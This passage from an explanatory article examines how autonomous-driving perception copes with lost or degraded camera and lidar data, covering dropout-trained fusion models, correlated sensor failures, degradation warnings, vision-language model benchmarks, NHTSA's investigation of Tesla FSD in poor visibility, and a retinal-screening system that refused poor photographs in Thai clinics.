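Training has three phases. Zhang and colleagues first train the part that makes map B on images alone. Next they freeze most of the network and train only the two gates, with both sensors present in half of the examples, lidar missing in a quarter and cameras missing in a quarter. Finally they train the whole model at a low learning rate with the same mixture. These are their mAP results:

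| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| The same with plain dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| The same with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 68.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| The same with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| The same with Grace-BEV | 69.3 | 34.2 | 64.2 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
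| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Grace-BEV did not reduce performance on clean data and improved the scores by 0.4 to 1.4 points. It added 0.05 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. CMT, MoME and MEFormer score higher without lidar, but they are about twice the size of Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion. In this comparison, MoME beats CMT by 2.8 points without lidar and 0.4 without cameras, smaller margins than MoME's own paper reports.

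In this table, plain dropout lowered BEVFusion's score on clean data by 10.8 points. Yan and colleagues used nominally the same recipe, but their BEVFusion scored 68 with both sensors, 32 with cameras only and 63 with lidar only, almost the same as Grace-BEV. The order of training may explain the difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained Grace-BEV all at once instead of in phases, it scored only 41.6 on clean data and 4.8 without lidar. A developer who tries dropout and loses accuracy should therefore check the training schedule before adding new parts to the model.

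The mix of training examples matters too. Grace-BEV scored 5.2 without lidar when it had never been trained with the lidar hidden, and 34.8 without cameras, instead of 63.6, when it had never been trained with the cameras hidden.

The gate for the camera maps contributes less than its description suggests. Its average weight on map A falls from 0.81 with a working lidar to about 0.49 with none, so the model doesn't fully switch to map B. With no lidar, the model scored 32.8 with the learned gate and 31.6 when forced to use only map B. Grace-BEV without lidar performs about as well as a detector that Zhang and colleagues trained only on cameras, which scored 32.6. That is a large improvement on zero, but less than half the score with both sensors.

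A fusion model that loses a sensor can do worse than a simpler model built for the remaining one, so comparing it with specialist models matters for safety. A cautious developer could run separate camera and lidar detectors alongside the fusion model. Yu and colleagues note that separate models withstand the loss of one sensor well but take more resources to run and maintain.

### When both sensors drop out

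Dropout training normally leaves at least one sensor working. In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) removed camera and lidar data independently, so some frames had neither. Their add-on module keeps the features from the last six frames and predicts missing features by adding a learned change to the most recent ones. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is and gives uncertain parts less weight. The detector needs no retraining.

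| Chance that each sensor is missing | Frames with neither | CMT | CMT with ModalPatch | UniBEV | UniBEV with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 70.1 | 70.1 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 60.5 | 68.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| 30% | 9% | 42.9 | 58.8 | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| 50% | 25% | 27.2 | 44.2 | 35.5 | 46.3 |

The results for CMT probably overstate the benefit. The version that Li and colleagues tested scored only 0.26 with cameras alone, so it seems to have been trained without dropout. UniBEV, which was designed for missing sensors, is a fairer test and still gained 3 to 11 points. BEVFusion gained only 3.7 points at a 50% drop rate.

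Random, independent losses produce short gaps. If each frame has a 50% chance of being lost, a gap lasts two frames on average, so the module can build on recent data. But a broken cable might leave a gap of minutes. After six missing frames, the module's memory of that sensor contains only its own predictions, and it can't predict a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the data stopped.

### How much a second sensor helps

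Suppose a camera and a lidar are each blind 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are blind at once 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or 22 minutes a year for a robotaxi that drives ten hours a day.

The sensors may also fail for the same reason. Heavy rain, for example, covers the camera's window in drops and weakens the lidar's echoes. Call p the share of time each sensor is blind and s the share of that blindness with a common cause. The time when both are blind is approximately

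both blind = s·p + ((1 − s)·p)²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 1% and s is a tenth, the result is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is about 11 times the result for independent failures, or about four hours a year for the same robotaxi.

| Share of blindness with a common cause | Both blind | Hours a year |
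|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0.108% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.503% | 18 |

When a common cause can disable two sensors at once, making each one's separate failures rarer barely changes the chance of losing both. A third sensor helps only if it keeps working when the other two fail together. Radar would be a good choice for fog, which hardly affects it, but a worse one for very heavy rain. Simulated snow was a severe common cause in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In the heaviest snow, the camera detector DETR3D scored 0.0, the lidar detector CenterPoint 1.3, and BEVFusion, which uses both sensors, 0.5. Grace-BEV raised BEVFusion's score only to 2.5, because neither sensor provided much usable data.

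The arithmetic also holds only if the software can work with either sensor alone. If a fusion model detects nothing without lidar, the car is blind the 1% of the time that the lidar is out, and the camera adds no protection. A model that needed both sensors would be blind almost 2% of the time, which is worse than having one sensor. Modality dropout therefore helps make the second sensor a backup, though the backup finds fewer objects than the complete system.

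### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Car companies disagree about whether a self-driving car needs lidar and radar. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its North American Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because their readings can conflict with the cameras' and the software then has to decide which to use. He said this was also why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

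The other argument for cameras is cost and scale. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, said in an interview that year that every extra sensor needs its own suppliers, calibration and software. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car sold, so Tesla can collect driving video from millions of customers. Xie and colleagues list lower cost and less computation as the main attractions of camera-only models.

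Waymo relies on sensors that fail in different conditions. In August 2024 it described its sixth-generation system as having cameras, lidar and radar with overlapping views in all directions, up to 500 m away, by day and night and in a range of weather. The system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, compared with the 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars that Liu and colleagues counted on Waymo's cars in 2022. Waymo has thus reduced the cost of its sensors while keeping all three kinds.

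The benchmarks partly support Musk's point about conflicting sensors, since dark images made BEVFusion worse than lidar alone. But training can reduce this problem. Grace-BEV raised the detectors' scores at all five severities of simulated darkness, in most cases by more than on clean data. Removing the second sensor also removes the conflict, but the car then has no backup when the remaining kind of sensor fails.

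The benchmarks are much weaker evidence about Tesla's cars. Camera detectors score far below lidar detectors on nuScenes, but they learned from a few hours of driving. Tesla trains on vastly more video, and neither company has published results for its detectors on a common test. More data can help a model estimate distance or recognize a dim shape, but it can't restore pixels that the sun has saturated.

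Extra cameras protect a car if one camera stops working, but the cameras share most other weaknesses. Suppose two forward cameras behind the same windshield are each blind 1% of the time, and 90% of that blindness comes from low sun, darkness or dirt that affects both. Both are then blind 0.9% of the time, so adding the second camera cuts the blind time by only a tenth. Crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust led US regulators to investigate Tesla's driver-assistance system.

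## How a system notices that it cannot see, and what happened when it did not

A car with a blinded camera can slow down, rely on another sensor or hand control back to its driver, but its software first has to detect the problem. Engineers call this degradation detection. It is difficult because an object detector can give the same output for a hidden pedestrian as for an empty road, so the software needs other signals.

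### Signals that a sensor has stopped seeing

A small network can detect dirt, water or ice on the lens. Developers train it on images from clean and dirty lenses to label each tile of the picture as clear, partly blocked or blocked. Movement also helps reveal dirt, because a mud spot stays on the same pixels while the scene shifts as the car drives. The network may miss kinds of blockage that were not in its training images, and fog or a low sun can obscure the view without leaving anything on the lens to detect.

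Software can also measure the picture directly, by counting saturated pixels or calculating the contrast between neighbouring areas. This is fast and needs no training, but an average over the whole picture can miss a small, dangerous blind spot. With the camera assumed in the rain examples, a car 100 m ahead covers about 36 by 30 pixels, or 0.05% of a 1920 × 1080 image. A patch of glare ten times that size would hide the car but saturate only 0.5% of the image, so an alarm set at 5% would not go off. The software therefore has to check the part of the image that shows the road ahead. Low contrast is also ambiguous, since a snowy field or the back of a white truck has little contrast even in clear air.

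A third method estimates uncertainty by running several networks, trained separately on the same data, and comparing their outputs. If three networks give a pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the disagreement indicates high uncertainty. But if glare has turned the pedestrian into a white patch, all three may classify the road as empty, and the method will then give a low uncertainty estimate even though the networks missed the pedestrian.

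An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an image is compared with the training images. A simple version uses the features inside the detector's network. For each feature f, the software knows the average μ and the standard deviation σ over clean images, and it calculates

d = √( ((f₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((f₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … )

With two independent features that follow bell curves, only 1% of clean images have a distance from the average, d, above 3.03. A foggy image whose features lie 3 and 4 standard deviations from the average has a d of 5 and sets off the alarm. So would a carnival float in perfect light, because d measures how unusual an image is, not how much the system can see. A missed alarm is worse, and it can happen when developers add many foggy images to the training data. Fog then no longer counts as unusual, even when it is too thick to see through. Adding those images can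 therefore improve a detector in fog while weakening the alarm.

The last signal is disagreement between sensors. Suppose the radar has tracked 20 vehicles in the camera's view over the past minute. A camera detector that normally finds 90% of vehicles should have found about 18. If it found six, bad luck is an implausible explanation, because the odds of that are about one in five billion if misses are independent. This signal comes closest to measuring recall on the road, but it needs traffic and a second sensor that still works. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but the same sun may blind both cameras. It can also check whether a tracked vehicle has disappeared without leaving the picture, but this doesn't help with vehicles it never detected.

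### Why confidence scores give no alarm

A detector's average confidence can rise when it misses objects, so the seemingly simpler method of warning the driver when confidence falls can fail. Suppose a detector finds four cars in clear conditions, two near ones with scores of 0.95 and 0.93 and two distant ones with scores of 0.90 and 0.60. Glare then hides the distant cars and slightly lowers the scores of the near ones. The average rises because the missed cars no longer count toward it.

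| | Scores | Average score | Cars found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.85 | 4 of 4 |
| Glare | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.92 | 2 of 4 |

When glare hides two of four cars, a detector's average confidence can rise, because the missed cars have no scores to pull the average down. If the glare hides all four, there are no scores to average. The same pattern appears in the real glare images that Mehra and colleagues selected, where most boxes were correct but most objects were missed.

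Boxes that score just below the threshold carry some information, as in the heavily pixelated photographs described in the first section. A sudden rise in the number of these boxes could therefore trigger a warning, but an object hidden by saturated pixels may produce no box at all.

### How early a warning has to come

At a motorway speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 m before braking. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², then takes another 30² / (2 × 7), or 64 m. The driver therefore needs a warning at least 109 m before a stationary obstacle. The table shows the effect of later warnings.

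| Warning before reaching the obstacle | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 109 m | stops in time |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 59 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 95 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds or less | 45 m or less | 108 km/h |

A warning 1.5 seconds ahead has no effect on the impact, because the driver has only just begun to brake. A driver who takes 3 seconds to look up from a phone and understand the situation would need 154 m to stop.

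The warning also has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears. With 60 m of visibility, it is too late to stop from this speed once a stopped car comes into view. A system that recognizes the fog early can slow down until it can stop within the distance it sees. With the same reaction time and braking, the limit at 60 m visibility is about 73 km/h.

### The price of a sensitive alarm

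Suppose a degradation detector wrongly flags 1% of clear frames. At 12 frames a second, that is 432 false flags an hour, which no driver would tolerate. The software can wait for several flagged frames in a row before warning the driver. If the errors were independent, waiting for three would reduce false warnings to about one in 23 hours and delay a real warning by a quarter of a second. But a pale truck or a bright reflection can stay in view for a second or two, so errors in neighbouring frames are often related. Waiting two seconds to rule these cases out uses up 60 of the 109 metres.

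Dangerous blindness is also rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false warnings. Suppose a car is dangerously blind for one minute in every 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) of driving.

| Alarm threshold | Blind minutes flagged | Clear minutes flagged | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 7% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 33% |

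With the low threshold, the driver gets about a hundred needless warnings for every real one and will probably learn to ignore them, but the system misses half of the dangerous cases if the threshold is high.

A false alarm does more harm if the car brakes on its own. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2022), the US road-safety regulator, cited 758 reports of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The agency closed its investigation of 695,000 vehicles on 2 July 2026 because it had found little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The reports don't establish that degradation detection caused the braking, but they show that many drivers complain when a car slows for no visible reason.

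### Models that answer without seeing

Some developers want to add vision-language models to driving systems. These models take images and text and answer in words, so they could in principle report that a camera can't see. In 2025, Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 of them in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, using DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. The researchers asked the questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption and with only a black frame.

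The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what a given road user is doing, such as going ahead or turning left. People got 93.3% right with clean images.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
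| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Four of the seven models did about as well without the picture as with it. The questions give the object's position in the image, and an object near the centre of the front camera's view is usually a car going straight ahead. LLaVA-1.5 always answered "Going Ahead". Xie and colleagues had already rebalanced the answers, because in the original dataset 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement had that answer. With corrupted images, people's accuracy fell sharply, while most models' accuracy hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the loss of accuracy would conclude that the models were more robust than people.

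The scoring may also penalise models for rightly declining to answer, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The largest Qwen2-VL scored 23.5% with a black image, which is worse than guessing among three options. That would fit a model that often declined to choose.

Xie and colleagues then mentioned the corruption in the question, asking, for instance, about objects "in the snowy day". Most models' accuracy fell, by about 8 points for GPT-4o in snow and 13 in darkness, and some answers stated that the image didn't show enough to tell. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize degraded images but mention the problem only when prompted. The wording could explain part of the change, since models might hedge more when asked about snow even if the picture is clear. When asked directly to name the corruption, GPT-4o was right 40% of the time on average and the best model 52%.

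A vision-language model identified the corruption in the camera images and chose a matching restoration network, and a separate detector processed the cleaned images. Averaged over six corruptions, the mAP of the camera detector BEVFormer rose from 20.1 to 25.1, against 41.6 on clean images. The test was favourable to the method because each restoration network had been trained on the corruption it was meant to remove. To save computation, the vision-language model runs only when conditions change, which suits fog better than the sudden glare at a tunnel exit.

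*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question with newer models and real bad weather. It has more than 13,000 test questions on about 1,300 frames of camera, lidar and radar data, with the lidar and radar drawn as maps seen from above. One type of question asks whether a particular sensor sees a particular object fully, partly or not at all. Others ask for a safe action or the riskiest place in the scene, or ask whether a planned path is safe. Scores are the percentage of correct answers.

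| Model | How well a sensor sees | Cautious action | Finding the risk | Judging a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 92.2 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 34.2 | 99.8 | 60.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 13.5 | 99.5 | 55.1 | 60.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (built for driving) | 12.2 | 99.6 | 56.8 | 42.5 |

The models nearly always chose the cautious action, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that the models recognize uncertainty. But the two models that were worst at judging what a sensor could see chose caution more than 99% of the time, so their caution can't depend much on that judgment. If caution is almost always the right answer in this part of the test, a model could score 99% by choosing it every time, much as LLaVA-1.5 did with "Going Ahead". A car that drove this way would slow down constantly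 without identifying which part of the road was dangerous.

The effect of the weather itself is less clear than the paper suggests. GPT-5 was right about the sensors in 39.6% of cases in normal weather, 37.8% in fog and 48.2% in snow, and Gemini did slightly better in fog than in normal weather. Gemini's scores may also be too high, because the researchers used the same model to refine the reference answers. Human reviewers then checked the questions and approved nearly all of them.

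Training helps, at least on the kind of question the model was trained on. Yan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL, first on clear weather and then on bad weather. Its score for judging what a sensor sees rose from 41.3 to 66.3. On DriveBench, which has different scenes and questions, the gain was between 0.1 and 2.4 points, so most of the improvement was specific to the original benchmark.

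### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system that was supposed to warn the driver when the cameras could not see well enough.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. At that stage the agency asked broadly whether the system reacted properly to poor visibility.

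On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, one fatal, and was reviewing six more incidents. The investigation covered 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA had also narrowed the alleged defect to the failure of degradation detection "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. By the arithmetic above, a warning at that point is too late to make a difference.

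Tesla's files recorded other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Software could treat a lost track as a sign of trouble, but it gets no such sign from a vehicle it never detected.

The timing of Tesla's response also drew NHTSA's attention. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla later told the agency that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a modest claim, because a warning that comes a second earlier can affect a crash without preventing it. In the document opening its engineering analysis, NHTSA raised concerns about both the original system and the updated one. In March the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which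 cars had it.

In April 2025 Tesla said on an earnings call that it had developed "direct photon counting", which would eliminate the cameras' problems with glare. The phrase seems to mean that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of the processed picture. This could help when the image processor discards detail. A sensor with 4,096 brightness levels might record a bright road as 3,000 and a car on it as 2,900, while the processed picture shows both as pure white. But when glare saturates the sensor, the raw readings lose that difference too, so the technique can reduce the problem without eliminating it. It also cannot restore light that fog or dust has blocked.

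NHTSA asked for the test results on photon counting in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026. Its 24 requests cover most of the quantities discussed in this section:

| Request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time from the first obstruction of the view to its detection, and to the warning | Shows whether the driver could have stopped |
| Confidence threshold for each warning | Sets the balance between misses and false alarms |
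| Correct and wrong decisions by the software that detects poor visibility | Gives its error rates |
| Changes since April 2023 to reduce false braking, and any increase in misses | Shows what Tesla gave up for fewer false alarms |
| Reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing its chime in 2024 | A quieter alert annoys drivers less and is easier to overlook |
| Miles driven each month in each driving mode | Allows a crash rate |

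The letter also asks for everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that it shows radar catching what cameras miss, which may be right, but the title is weak evidence. The same article quotes messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and argued that ordinary radar made the system worse.

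Tesla's answers are mostly secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply confidential permanently, because they would show competitors how FSD works in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply has no public version. Tesla asked for confidentiality again in December 2025, for data on 22 incidents, and in March 2026, for data on eight more. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reports that Tesla has publicly said it updated its cameras and improved its software, and that in June 2026 it settled a lawsuit over the fatal crash on undisclosed terms.

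Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, warning thresholds and false braking. It is unclear whether Tesla met that date. The investigation appears to still be open in early December 2026, with no recall or closure reported. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean finishing this one by September 2027.

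The defect therefore remains an allegation. The nine crashes show that the system can fail to warn in time, but not how often it does, because drives on which the warning came early enough produce no crash reports. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform analysis of crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### Limits on where and when a system may drive

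A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its operator has to decide in advance which conditions it may drive in. These conditions, known as the operational design domain, can cover streets, speeds, times of day and weather. Ideally, they would be well within what tests have shown the car can handle.

Operators suspend service when the weather is bad enough. Waymo paused its rides in the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025 after the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service to invited riders in Austin in June 2025, it warned them in its rules that rides might be limited or unavailable in bad weather. NHTSA had asked Tesla how these cars would cope with poor weather, and the company asked to keep its answers confidential, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Tesla seeks to keep Texas robotaxi data under wraps, regulator says*.

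A weather rule is easy to apply and needs no degradation detection, but it is crude. Rain, most of it light, fell in Cardington for 1,062 hours in two years, so a robotaxi there that stopped for any rain would lose about 6% of its hours, many of them when demand is high. The rule would also let the car drive towards a low sun on a dry day. A limit based on the rain rate would miss drops on the camera's window, as at Cardington. Operators therefore still need to check continuously what the sensors see.

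Tesla presents the limits of its supervised system differently. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each matches what the system can do in tests. A driver who believes such a statement may supervise less closely in weather that impairs the cameras. The agency notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

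Outsiders have trouble checking whether a crash occurred within a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is intended for. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that, in a lawsuit by the *Washington Post*, a US judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions were confidential. But the judge found that NHTSA hadn't shown that releasing the data on operational design domains would cause harm.

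### What refusal cost in Thai eye clinics

A Google system from the late 2010s shows the effects of a strict check on image quality. Its neural network detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there had been sending the photographs to specialists and waiting weeks for a result, while the network could answer within minutes.

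Developers designed the system to refuse photographs too poor for a reliable answer. In the first six months it refused 21% of 1,838 photographs. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, so the photographs came out dim or blurred. If refusals were independent, 38% of patients with one photograph of each eye would have had at least one refused. The true share was probably lower, since a badly lit room spoils both photographs.

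The rules required the nurse to refer a patient with a refused image to a specialist, often at another hospital on another day, which for some patients meant a long journey and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated when the system refused pictures that looked fine to them, and some discouraged patients from joining the study to spare them the trip. Refusing poor images was defensible, because a wrong "no disease" would have been worse for a patient who was going blind. But the developers had set the standard with good photographs in mind, and the clinics' lighting made refusals common instead of rare.

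The researchers worked with the clinics to change the procedure so that a specialist would first review the refused photograph and the patient's medical records, instead of every such patient having to travel. They also planned to involve nurses and patients in designing later versions of the system.
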